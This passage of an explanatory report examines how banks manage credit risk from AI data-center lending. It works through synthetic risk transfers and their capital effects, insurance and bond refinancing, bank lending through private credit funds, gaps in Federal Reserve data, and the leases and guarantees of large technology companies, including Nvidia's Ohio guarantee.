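The transfer also reduces the capital the bank needs. Under US rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and must hold capital against the result. The standardized rules in force at the start of 2026 give an ordinary business loan a weight of 100%, so the pool counts as $1 billion. A bank that holds capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets needs $100 million for the pool.

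If the investors deposit their $125 million in cash and regulators accept the transfer, that part requires no capital. A formula sets the weight for the other $875 million. Leaving out a term too small to matter here, it is:

Risk weight = 12.5 × 0.5K × e^(−(A − K) ÷ 0.5K) ÷ (1 − A)

A is the share of the pool that investors cover, 0.125. K is the basic capital charge on the loans, 0.08 for ordinary business loans with no late payments. The result is about 19%, but the rules set a minimum of 20%. The $875 million therefore counts as $175 million, and the bank needs $17.5 million of capital instead of $100 million. Federal regulators have been working on a revision of the capital rules since 2023, which could change these figures.

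The saving is smaller for some construction loans, which might be the ones the bank most wants to protect. The rules give a weight of 150% to certain real estate loans in which the developer has invested little of its own money. K is then 0.12, and the formula gives the bank's part a weight of 79%. The same $125 million of protection reduces the required capital from $150 million to $69 million.

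Data-center loans are also a poor fit for the usual deal, which covers a large and varied pool. If the bank loses half of what it is owed whenever a borrower defaults, 25 defaults in a pool of 100 loans of $10 million each would use up the investors' $125 million. In a pool of four loans of $250 million each, one default would be enough.

Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at Cheyne Capital, told the Financial Times that such a pool is "extremely concentrated", with few operators and significant construction risk, and that investors expect to be paid more for it. Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said of the loans' size, "Banks very quickly start choking." Both work for firms that invest in risk transfers and can charge more when banks are desperate, but the arithmetic supports their point about concentration.

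### Does the risk really leave the banks?

Nonbank investors have now promised to cover part of any losses on about €630 billion of euro-area banks' loans. If they covered losses up to 12.5% of that amount, as in the example, they could lose about €79 billion. The European Central Bank warned in November that banks' growing reliance on these investors could threaten financial stability, according to *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers* (Storz, 2026), a box in the ECB's November review, covers the subject.

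The investors may have borrowed from banks, in which case the first bank has passed part of its risk to another bank. If they borrowed half of their $125 million, a pool loss of $125 million would wipe out their own $62.5 million and leave their lenders with nothing to collect from the deal. But the investors' own money absorbs losses first, so a pool loss of $60 million would cost those lenders nothing. And because the investors paid in cash at the start, the first bank keeps its protection even if they go bankrupt. Both points are much less reassuring if the first bank also lent them the money.

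Protection can also expire before the loans are repaid. If that happened in the example and no investor would renew the contract, the bank would again need $100 million of capital and would have to find another $82.5 million, probably when capital was scarce. A bank can avoid this by buying protection that lasts as long as the loans. It would still have trouble protecting new loans in a bad market, but it could respond by making fewer of them.

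A third problem is that the bank can use the capital it saves to take on the same risk again. The $82.5 million saved is enough to support another $825 million of ordinary business loans. If the bank lends the full $825 million to similar data centers and 15% of both pools is lost, it loses $25 million on the first pool and about $124 million on the second. The total is almost the $150 million it would have lost with no protection and no new loans. The transfer makes the bank safer only if it leaves some of the capital unused or lends to borrowers whose ability to repay doesn't depend on AI.

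The ECB's review finds that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially affect euro-area banks through their direct exposure, but could hurt them through their close links with nonbanks, such as risk transfers.

### Insurance and bonds

Some banks have turned to insurers instead. Barclays has insured some of its AI infrastructure loans, and HSBC has considered it, according to The Korea Daily. The insurer typically covers 20 to 50% of a loan, for a premium equal to 50 to 70% of the return the bank expects on that part.

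Insuring part of a loan can make sense for a bank despite the premium. If a $100 million loan earns the bank $2.5 million a year and the bank insures 40% of it, the premium is $500,000 to $700,000. The bank keeps about three-quarters of its income with 60% of the original exposure. It can also lend more within its internal limits, but it now depends on the insurer's ability to pay. More than 70 insurers now offer this cover, so a bank can spread that risk among several of them.

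Other banks plan how to pass the loans on before the borrower has drawn the money. In August 2026, a group led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of junk-rated debt on a Texas data center that Anthropic has leased with Google's backing, according to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid. The banks intended to refinance the loans with bonds as soon as the borrower had drawn them. They would then carry the risk for months instead of years, if bond investors were still buying.

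Bond investors have become more selective. Sales of US data-center bonds backed by leases or mortgages reached $21.9 billion by 6 November, about the same as a year earlier, but sales in the latest three months were down 19.9%. At the year-to-date pace, full-year sales would be about $26 billion, below the $30 billion to $40 billion that analysts at several banks had expected. The Texas deal alone is about two-thirds the size of this year's sales to 6 November, so it would need other kinds of bond buyers.

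### How banks are changing their lending

Selling risk after making a loan is harder than not taking it on, so banks have also changed how they lend. Ni reported in July that Regions Financial treats AI as a credit concentration, which requires a bank to add up loans that sit in different departments. For example, a bank with $10 billion of tier 1 capital might have committed $600 million to data-center developers, $500 million to chip companies, $400 million to utilities for new substations and $300 million to private credit funds. No single department would have a worrying amount, but the bank's total AI exposure would equal 18% of its tier 1 capital. The bank could then set a limit for the total and turn down loans that would exceed it.

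Lenders now also consider the local opposition that Crosman described in August when they make credit decisions. In April 2026, for example, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, to last until November 2027. According to The Decoder, the governor vetoed it on 24 April because it would have blocked a $550 million project at a former paper mill, and the veto stood. Tech Newsday nevertheless describes the moratorium as a statewide ban. Even an unsuccessful bill can matter to a lender, because a developer has to finish its building before it can collect rent.

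The threat in Texas could be much larger. After the November elections, the state's governor-elect called for an immediate halt to data-center construction, according to *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. A halt that covered projects already under way could delay the campus financed by the $23.25 billion loan. Banks can protect themselves on new loans by withholding money until the developer has its permits and power contracts, but changing the terms of loans they have already signed is much harder.

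By mid-November, banks around the world had tightened their standards for AI data-center loans, according to a Reuters report cited by The Korea Daily. Chris Fogt, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, said lenders had rushed in over the past year and were now working out how much more risk they could take. Many banks that made the Oracle loans learned how they would sell them only after signing. Moniot advises a bank's chief risk officer to ask how the bankers intend to sell a multibillion-dollar loan to a single project before approving it.

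## How much risk reaches banks through private credit?

Banks lend to the private credit funds that finance some AI data centers, so they take back part of the risk they avoid or sell. That risk is reduced because a fund's investors lose their money before the bank does. A rough estimate suggests that banks' losses through the funds' AI loans would be modest even in a severe bust. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the banks' lending to these funds depends on AI, and Fed officials have warned that their data may miss some of that lending.

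### Lending to a lender

In the simplest chain, a bank lends to a fund and the fund lends to a data-center developer. The developer pays interest to the fund, which uses part of it to pay interest to the bank. The bank's claim is on the fund or on the loans the fund owns, so it can't seize the data center.

Lending through a fund is usually safer for a bank than lending directly to the developer. Suppose a fund lends the developer of the $1 billion site $800 million, and borrows 65% of that, $520 million, from a bank. If the tenant leaves and the site sells for $600 million, the fund loses $200 million but can still repay the bank in full. A bank that had made the $800 million loan itself would have lost the $200 million. In return for taking the first losses, the fund's investors keep the difference between the interest the developer pays and the interest the bank charges.

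Capital rules encourage banks to lend this way. A Fed official quoted in *FRB To Require Detailed Reporting On Nonbank Lenders*, on the regulatory news site FindKnowDo, said the rules adopted after the 2008 crisis made it more expensive for a bank to lend to a creditworthy company than to a fund that lends to similar companies. For example, a bank that holds capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets needs $65 million for a $650 million business loan. If it instead lends that amount against a pool of loans, and investors cover the first 35% of losses, the rules may treat its loan as a securitization with the minimum risk weight of 20%, in which case the bank needs only $13 million.

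### What the bank can claim

The risk to the bank depends on what secures its loan.

| Type of bank loan | Who has to pay for the bank to be repaid | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line secured on the fund's loans | The companies the fund has lent to | The loans are worth less than the fund reports |
| Credit line secured on investors' promised money | The fund's investors, such as pension funds and insurers | The investors can't or won't pay |
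| Loan to a special-purpose entity | The companies whose loans the entity owns | The entity owns only a few, similar loans |

A bank that lends against a fund's loans limits the fund's borrowing to a percentage of their value. At 65%, a fund with $1 billion of loans can borrow $650 million. If the loans fall in value to $900 million, the limit drops to $585 million, and a fund that has borrowed the full amount has to repay $65 million or pledge more loans.

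Banks also lend to private funds through credit lines secured on money that investors have promised but not yet paid in, often called subscription lines. Suppose investors have promised a fund $1 billion and paid in $200 million. A bank might lend the fund $300 million, secured on the remaining $800 million. If the fund's first data-center loan then fails, the investors still owe the $800 million, so very little AI risk reaches the bank. This protection shrinks as the fund collects the promised money and lends it out, which is why older funds tend to borrow against their loans instead.

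A fund can also move some of its loans into a special-purpose entity, which then borrows from the bank. If the fund goes bankrupt, its other creditors usually can't claim those loans. But if the loans go bad, the bank usually has no claim on the rest of the fund. Two hundred loans to dentists, trucking companies and software firms are good security, but four data-center loans have the same weakness as the concentrated pools that investors in risk transfers complain about.

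### A 35% cushion

Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of loans. A bank supplied $650 million of the money, and investors supplied the other $350 million. The investors bear all losses until their money is gone:

| Loss on the fund's loans | Investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (10%) | $100 million | Nothing |
| $350 million (35%) | $350 million | Nothing |
| $500 million (50%) | $350 million | $150 million |
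| $700 million (70%) | $350 million | $350 million |

A 35% loss is far worse than 35% of borrowers defaulting, because the fund usually recovers something from each default. If it recovers 60 cents on the dollar, seven-eighths of its loans have to default before the bank loses anything. If it recovers only 30 cents, perhaps because the collateral is second-hand chips, half of its loans have to default.

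The cushion protects the bank much less if the borrowers are all alike. For example, the fund might have made ten data-center loans of $100 million each, with a 5% chance of each defaulting this year and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. The bank loses money only if at least eight of the ten default. If the defaults are independent, the odds of that are about one in 600 million. If all ten borrowers depend on the same demand for computing and always default together, the odds are one in 20, and the bank would lose $150 million. Under the favorable capital treatment, it might have set aside $13 million for its loan to the fund.

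### Old prices

A bank can protect itself when the fund's loans lose value, but only if it knows they have. Bonds trade publicly, so their prices change daily, but a private loan may never trade, and the fund's manager usually estimates its value every quarter. The manager has reasons to estimate high, since a lower value reduces how much the fund can borrow and often reduces the manager's fees.

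If the loans in the example are really worth $800 million but the fund still reports $1 billion, the bank believes its cushion is 35% when it is only 19%, or $150 million. With an accurate value, the bank could have demanded a $130 million repayment. Many contracts let the bank revalue a loan after a missed payment, but a half-built data center can lose much of its value long before a payment is due.

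Banks learned the price of the New Mexico campus loan by trying to sell it. A fund that holds a similar loan to maturity gets no bids to help it value the loan. *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fed was looking into how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks value private credit loans. The Fed also asked about the banks' total exposure, risk management and collateral quality.

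### When many funds want cash at once

A private credit fund can draw on the unused part of its bank credit line to pay investors who ask for their money back. This increases what the fund owes the bank and reduces the investor equity that would absorb losses before the bank does.

Suppose a fund with $1 billion of loans has borrowed $400 million from a $650 million bank credit line, and investors' money covers the other $600 million. Some investors withdraw $250 million, which the fund borrows from the bank, raising its debt to $650 million. If the loans then lose half their value, the bank loses $150 million, whereas it would have lost nothing without the withdrawals.

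A bank could manage one such fund, but a bank with 20 of them would have to find $5 billion, perhaps within days and while its other borrowers were also drawing on their credit lines. Funds can limit withdrawals, and many private funds don't allow any until the loans have been repaid. Limits protect the bank's cushion, but they also frighten investors and make it harder for the fund to raise new money. A fund that can neither borrow nor limit withdrawals has to sell loans.

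Several business development companies had restricted withdrawals by April 2026. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that the Fed was asking major banks about their exposure to private credit after a surge in withdrawals and a rise in troubled loans. Examiners wanted to know how much stress the industry was under and whether it could spread.

### How much banks have lent to nonbanks

Loans to nonbank financial companies now account for much of US banks' loan growth. In the last quarter of 2025, these loans grew by about $130 billion, or 7.3%, while all other bank loans together grew by $31 billion, according to S&P Global's Lawson and Villaluz (2026). Some of the recent growth comes from reclassified loans.

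The totals vary with what each source counts:

| Source | What it counts | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, reported by International Business Times | Commitments to all nonbank financial companies | Mid-2026 | More than $2.8 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Same | End of 2025 | $2.6 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Commitments to private equity, business development companies and private credit | End of 2025 | About $650 billion |
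| FDIC, reported by Hill | Loans to nonbanks | 2025 | $1.4 trillion |
| Lawson and Villaluz | Loans to business credit intermediaries | End of 2025 | $378 billion |
| Buttle | Large banks' lending to private equity funds | Published October 2026 | $239 billion |

The end-2025 commitments come from the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of its May stability report. The $650 billion is about a quarter of the $2.6 trillion committed to nonbanks as a whole. It grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 14% for the total.

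*FDIC Sees Surging Growth In Bank Lending To Nonbanks* (Hill, 2026) reports the FDIC's figure of $1.4 trillion, which is smaller mainly because it leaves out money that borrowers haven't drawn. The S&P growth figures imply a higher loan total of about $1.9 trillion, presumably because the two differ in timing or definition. Depending on which loan total is used, nonbanks could still draw roughly $700 billion to $1.2 trillion.

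The $239 billion figure comes from *Large US banks' lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn* (Buttle, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America accounted for 80% of the latest quarterly increase. The figure is a poor measure of lending to private credit because private equity funds mostly buy companies instead of lending to them. They usually borrow from banks through subscription lines, which depend on investors' promises to contribute capital.

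Banks with more than $500 billion in assets hold 68% of the loans to nonbanks. At the end of 2025, JPMorgan held $238 billion of these loans and Wells Fargo held $212 billion. Wells Fargo's portfolio had grown by about 14% in one quarter.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found in August 2026 that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade but that insight into the market was limited, according to *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). This supports the worry that banks and funds are becoming more dependent on each other, but it is weak evidence about AI because the growth must have begun well before the AI boom.

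### How much of it is AI?

Most of this lending is unrelated to AI. Business credit intermediaries, which include direct lenders and business development companies, received only about 24% of the loans in the S&P breakdown. At the smallest banks that must report these loans in detail, mortgage lenders receive the largest share, 41.5%.

There doesn't appear to be a published estimate of the AI share. The Fed hasn't said how much of its nearly $1 trillion figure is loans to private credit vehicles.

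Stefan Hepp estimates that private credit for AI infrastructure totals about $200 billion. If banks had supplied 65% of that money, as in the example, they would have lent the funds roughly $130 billion for AI, equal to 5% of the $2.6 trillion of commitments to nonbanks and 20% of the $650 billion for private equity and private credit. The true figure is probably lower, because insurers and funds with little or no debt made some of the loans, and foreign banks lent to some of the other funds.

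If all of the funds' AI loans lost half their value, the total loss would be $100 billion. The funds' investors would bear $70 billion of it and banks $30 billion. The banks' share would be less than 2% of the large US banks' combined tier 1 capital of about $1.7 trillion.

How much banks lose depends on how evenly the losses are spread across funds. If half the funds lost 80% on their AI loans and the other half lost 20%, total losses would still be $100 billion, but banks would lose $45 billion. Investors in the healthier funds would have money left over but no duty to share it with the other funds' banks.

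Private credit for AI is also growing. If it reached the $800 billion that Morgan Stanley projected for 2025 to 2028, and everything else stayed the same, the $30 billion loss would become $120 billion, or about 7% of the banks' capital.

Some AI exposure falls outside this calculation. The Fed groups special-purpose entities with securitized loans, and commitments in that category grew faster than in any other in 2025. The category could include a bank's loan to an entity that owns a data center, even if no private credit fund was involved. Private credit funds have also lent heavily to software companies. Those loans, like the banks' own software loans, could go bad because AI succeeds.

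### What the Fed's data leave out

In October 2026, "several participants" at the Fed's policy meeting warned about gaps in supervisors' data, according to minutes released on 18 November. International Business Times reports that the exposure they had in mind includes "credit lines to private credit funds and other complex linkages."

The minutes of the Fed's January meeting had already said that the financing of AI infrastructure in "opaque private markets warranted monitoring," according to Invezz's *Fed minutes expose a blind spot* (2026). In between, Vigna (2026) argued in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* that poor visibility was a problem for banks that were increasing their lending to nonbanks.

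Banks report their loans to funds, but the official quoted by FindKnowDo said a single regulatory category combines hedge funds, private equity firms, private credit funds and business development companies.

To separate them, the Fed uses industry codes, data from outside vendors and an algorithm that matches borrowers' names. Its latest update reclassified enough borrowers to raise the estimate for private equity and private credit by $261 billion, or two-thirds, with no new lending. Without the change, the estimate would have been about $390 billion instead of $650 billion.

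To measure how much funds have lent to AI companies, supervisors need to know what each fund owns, which even a complete list of funds wouldn't show. Publicly traded business development companies publish lists of their investments, but most private funds don't. A bank that lends against a fund's loans normally receives a list of them, so banks already have some of the missing information. A bank that provides a subscription line may know much less, because it relies on the fund's investors for repayment.

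The lists matter because the same borrower can turn up several times. Say a bank caps its exposure to one developer at $1 billion. It lends the developer $800 million directly and also finances 65% of the loans held by three funds, each of which has lent the developer $200 million. Another $390 million of the bank's money then depends on the developer, for a total of $1.19 billion. The bank could catch this by comparing its own files. If the three funds borrowed from three different banks, only a supervisor could see the connection.

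In their remark in the minutes, the participants describe a problem but don't propose a solution. The most concrete remedy under discussion, given in the headline of the FindKnowDo article, is to require banks to report their lending to nonbanks in more detail. That would help with the lumped categories, but it would reveal AI exposure only if banks also had to report the main borrowers behind each fund.

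In the meantime, regulators are asking banks directly. The Fed's Michelle Bowman told Congress in June that supervisors were collecting data on where bank money goes in private credit, according to American Banker's *Bank prudential regulators House testimony*. She added that transparency in the sector was inherently hard to get.

### Is the worry overdone?

Greg Hertrich, head of US depository strategies at the investment bank Nomura, thinks investors have misunderstood the risk. Asked in April how concerned he was, he replied, "I don't think that it would rise to a top three" (Stovall, 2026, *Banks and the not so 'hidden' exposure to private credit*). He said that for most of the banks Nomura deals with, the companies at the end of the lending chain would have to cause a very large and permanent loss before it became a banking problem.

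The 35% cushion supports his view, at least for a fund with many different borrowers. Hertrich also notes that banks have more capital and lend a smaller share of the collateral's value than in earlier crises. Insurers, which hold a lot of private credit, are less likely than banks to face a sudden demand for cash, since they owe most of their money to policyholders years from now.

He is less convincing when he says that bankers and regulators have watched the growth closely. They have, but six months later several of the Fed's own policymakers doubted that supervisors had the data they needed. He was also talking about lending to nonbanks in general, and a fund full of data-center loans is much less diversified than the typical fund.

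David Bishop, an analyst at the investment bank Hovde, called the credit quality of these loans "largely a nonissue" in February. Only 0.14% of them were delinquent at the end of 2025, according to Lawson and Villaluz. The low rate is a good sign for the funds but little evidence about the companies they lend to. A fund can keep paying its bank while several of its borrowers are in default, because it has income from its other loans and its investors bear the first losses. According to Hogan Lovells' *June 2026 Fed report highlights banking resilience* (2026), a Fed report in June also found that delinquencies looked benign, but several prominent nonbanks had recently defaulted and examiners were watching banks' direct and indirect exposure.

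Fed governor Lisa Cook said on 1 October that private credit didn't seem to be adding to the risks facing the financial system for now, though she too wanted more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Her view is compatible with the participants' warning four weeks later, because the banking system can look safe on the best available evidence even when that evidence has gaps.

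The gaps matter more for some banks than for the system. Bishop also said the growth still needed watching because some banks' exposures were large relative to their capital. Loans to business credit intermediaries make up 2.8% of all US bank loans, but 45% of loans at State Street, which mainly serves investment funds, and 20% at Morgan Stanley's main bank. At EverBank, a much smaller lender with $46 billion of assets, loans to nonbanks of all kinds make up 42% of the total. If the funds that one of these banks lends to held mostly data-center debt, the industry-wide average would understate the risk to its shareholders.

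## How do AI companies' promises tie their lenders together?

Loans to different AI borrowers can fail together because many borrowers rely on the same few companies. Large technology companies and chipmakers sign leases on unfinished buildings, order equipment years ahead, guarantee weaker companies' obligations and buy shares in their own customers. Most of these promises make an individual loan safer, because a strong company pays when a weak one can't. But if a bank has twenty such loans, they may all depend on the same one or two strong companies.

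The Fed's November 2026 stability report was the first in at least six editions to have a section on data-center borrowing, according to Lichtenberg. The report put seven companies' promises at more than $3 trillion. Most of that is the companies' own future rent and orders, and only a small part is guarantees for others.

### Leases and purchase contracts

Suppose a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease on an unfinished data center for $100 million a year, planning to sell the computing power to an AI lab. The landlord borrows from a bank against the lease. If the lab fails after the building opens, the hyperscaler still owes the rent, so the landlord can still pay the bank. If the landlord fails during construction, the bank has to get the building finished before it can collect any rent.

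A company records a lease as a liability when the lease begins, which can be years after the company signs it. Until then, the hyperscaler's promise helps the landlord borrow without adding to the hyperscaler's reported debt.

Purchase contracts work in a similar way. In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it no longer wants the goods. A memory maker can borrow against such a contract with a chipmaker to build a factory. If an AI lab then fails and cancels its chip order, the chipmaker still has to pay for the memory. If the chipmaker fails, the memory maker's lenders are exposed.

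Some purchase commitments are looser than this. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) disclosed $279 billion of commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements until it places firm orders. A bank lending to one of Nvidia's suppliers would need to read the supplier's contract to know how much revenue is guaranteed.

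### Guarantees of chips and rent

Chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of GPUs that their customers pledge as collateral, according to EconoTimes. The neocloud that borrowed $750 million to buy $1 billion of chips still owed $476 million after two years. If it fails and the chips sell for $300 million, the lender loses $176 million. If the chipmaker had guaranteed a value of $500 million, it would pay the $200 million difference and the lender would recover the full $476 million.

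The chipmaker would probably have to pay when weak demand for computing was also hurting sales of its new chips. Each time it releases a better chip, it also lowers the value of the chips it has guaranteed.

A rent guarantee is simpler, because the guarantor pays the landlord if the tenant doesn't. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' rent. The neoclouds have set aside $712 million in escrow, which limits Nvidia's possible loss to about $2.8 billion. That maximum falls as they pay their rent over five to seven years.

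Nvidia has also made a much larger promise that works like a guarantee. It has agreed to rent computing power back from some of the neoclouds that buy its equipment, for up to $36 billion in total. The neoclouds can sell that capacity to other customers at better prices, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks as those customers use it. If nobody else wants the capacity, Nvidia pays for it, so a neocloud's lender can count on some revenue even in a slump, as long as Nvidia can afford to pay.

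### Suppliers that own part of their customers

According to 樊, suppliers' investments in their own customers can lead to what the Fed and the ECB call circular financing. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue. If the lab then fails, the shares become worthless, and the chipmaker has lost the $3 billion it spent making the chips, along with any future sales to the lab.

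The lab's lenders have no claim on the chipmaker, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts. The chipmaker's investment still protects them somewhat at first, since it covers bills the lab would otherwise have to borrow to pay. The chipmaker might also rescue the lab to keep a large customer, but it has no duty to. A lender that mistook the $10 billion of chip sales for evidence of outside demand would overestimate the financial strength of both the chipmaker and the lab.

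### The Fed's data on seven companies

The Fed's figures cover Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed doesn't separate guarantees from purchase contracts, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings closest to 30 June:

| | Federal Reserve | Cape Fear Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | More than $800 billion | Not estimated |
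| Leases not yet begun | More than $1 trillion | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase contracts | Included in the figure below | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees | More than $2 trillion, with purchase contracts | $115 billion |
| Total, without debt | More than $3 trillion | $3.18 trillion |

EconoTimes reports that the debt had passed $800 billion by the middle of the year. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that it would pass that amount by the end of the year. Whichever date is right, the other promises total nearly four times the debt.

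That ratio overstates how much the companies owe. Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value." A nominal total counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due tomorrow. The 15-year lease at $100 million a year would count as $1.5 billion. At an interest rate of 6.5%, its payments are worth about $940 million today, or about $780 million if the lease starts in three years.

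Discounting matters much less for purchase contracts. Nvidia expects to pay $267 billion of its $279 billion in supply commitments by January 2029. But those payments buy components that Nvidia can turn into chips and sell, and a hyperscaler's rent buys the use of a data center, whereas repaying a bond brings in nothing new. The Fed notes that its figures for these promises are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

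The total can also count the same money twice, because it includes promises made at different points in the same supply chain. If a hyperscaler contracts to buy $10 billion of chips, and the chipmaker contracts to buy $3 billion of memory to make them, the promises add up to $13 billion, even though the hyperscaler's $10 billion would cover both. Some of the promises also have little to do with AI. For example, Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts includes content as well as equipment and energy.

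In other ways the total is too low. It leaves out deals the seven companies have signed since June, and it leaves out companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose promises are often riskier. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion.

### How much of it is guarantees?

Some news coverage implied that the technology companies had promised far more support to others than they have. The Chinese news service 财联社, for example, described the whole $3 trillion as future leases and backstop guarantees and left out purchase contracts, the largest part.

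Cape Fear Advisors found that guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of the total. Alphabet accounts for $51.4 billion of them, Broadcom for $29 billion, Meta for $28 billion, Nvidia for $3.5 billion and Oracle for $3.3 billion. Most of Alphabet's share is "credit backstops" for data-center entities. Without those, the guarantees would be about 2.3% of the total.

Nvidia's filing matches the figures for its guarantees and supply commitments, but this is a partial check because Nvidia accounts for only 3% of the guarantees. Meta's figure is plausible because its main guarantee covers the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which raised just over $27 billion of debt.

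Guarantees are a small share of the total even under a broad definition. The 4% figure uses a narrow one, which excludes Nvidia's $36 billion of promises to rent computing from neoclouds and $20 billion of data-center leases that Nvidia signed and expects to pass on to other companies. Including those would raise the share to about 5%. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, signed in August, would raise it to about 8%.

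On the generous definition, the guarantees come to about $276 billion, which is a small share of $3 trillion but still a lot of money, and they fall due only when something has already gone wrong. The leases could also cause losses if an AI lab failed and a hyperscaler had to keep paying rent on a building it had meant to fill with that lab's work. Cape Fear Advisors accepts the Fed's main conclusion that the largest companies could lose much more in a downturn than their reported debts suggest.

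### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The Ohio guarantee covers part of a campus that SB Energy, majority-owned by SoftBank, is building on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The first part will supply 4.25 gigawatts to computers, about 25 times as much as Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus. Nvidia can choose to support a second part of nearly the same size.

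In return, the site will use Nvidia's computing equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. These expected sales give Nvidia good reason to help its customer get a building.

The companies also own shares in one another. Nvidia, which guarantees OpenAI's lease, announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in OpenAI's landlord, SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026). OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in SB Energy a few months earlier, as Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026).

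Investors disliked an earlier version of the deal. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in one day in July after reports that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

### What happens if OpenAI defaults

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes what happens if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent. SB Energy first has to look for another tenant at the same price and, if it can't find one, try to sell the site. Nvidia then pays only the remaining shortfall, up to the cap, and OpenAI has to repay Nvidia.

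Dina's headline separates the buildings too sharply from OpenAI's obligations. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that Nvidia's filing describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments," and that the guaranteed minimum value also includes power and transmission costs. The guarantee doesn't cover the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes.

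SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases. Suppose it owes lenders $10 billion on one finished phase, and Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value of $11 billion. Ignoring legal costs and missed interest, a default by OpenAI could end in several ways:

| Outcome | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose | Lenders would lose without the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tenant pays the same rent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
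| Site sells for $8 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Site sells for $4 billion | $7 billion | Nothing | $6 billion |
| Site sells for $4 billion and Nvidia can pay only half | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $6 billion |

The first outcome is least likely when the guarantee matters most. The State of AI points out that SB Energy would be looking for a tenant just after OpenAI, the best-known AI lab, had failed to pay its rent. Credit would probably be scarce, and few companies could take on several gigawatts in rural Ohio even in a good year. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would also be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent, though it would be worth more if OpenAI had missed payments but later recovered.

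### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

The guarantee doesn't yet protect anyone, because it generally takes effect for each phase only when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects to complete the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. If OpenAI failed in 2027, a bank that had financed construction would have an unfinished building and probably no claim on Nvidia under this guarantee.

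The guarantee should still help a construction lender, because it makes the finished building easier to refinance. A long-term lender that wouldn't rely on OpenAI's rent alone might accept the same rent if Nvidia guaranteed it.

The protection also shrinks during each 20-year lease. That is reasonable if SB Energy repays its debt steadily, but a lender whose principal is due at the end could have less protection by then. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Lenders would then depend on OpenAI, whose rating could later fall.

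Nvidia's guarantee covers the land, power and building shell, but not loans against the chips inside. If OpenAI or another company borrows to buy the chips, its lender will need separate protection.

### One company behind many loans

Under the guarantee, Nvidia takes on some of the risk that a project lender would normally bear (Universal Asset Owners, 2026). Nvidia can currently afford a large loss. Its tax bill for the quarter to July was $11.8 billion, or 16.5% of its pre-tax income, which implies a net profit of about $60 billion. If all nine phases of the Ohio campus were open and each ended in the $7 billion shortfall from the example, Nvidia would owe $63 billion, about as much as it earned in that quarter.

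In the worst case, Nvidia would pay the full $105 billion and lose its investments of $1.5 billion in SB Energy and nearly $50 billion in AI labs. The total would be a little over $155 billion, or about eight months of profit at that rate. But an AI bust severe enough to cause those losses would also cut Nvidia's chip sales, so the company would have to pay from much lower profits. It might also owe its suppliers for components that customers no longer wanted.

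Nvidia is one of the stronger companies making such promises. Oracle, also among the Fed's seven, has a credit rating one notch above junk. If OpenAI stops paying Oracle, Oracle's landlord has some protection, but less than it would have if its tenant were Microsoft. The $3 trillion total adds up all seven companies' promises without adjusting for how reliable each company is.

When such a promise fails, other lenders usually lose money before banks do. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. But banks lend to some of these companies, so part of the loss could still reach the banks.

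Nvidia has also joined Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR in a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside lenders and investors for AI infrastructure, Fortune reported in August. The money would come from many sources, but its safety could depend heavily on the success of Nvidia and its customers.

A bank can misjudge this kind of risk even if it prices each loan correctly. Suppose it lends $100 million to each of ten data centers and would lose half of a loan if that data center's tenant failed. In 99 years out of 100, each tenant has a 4% chance of failing, independently of the others. In the remaining year, an AI bust causes all ten to fail.

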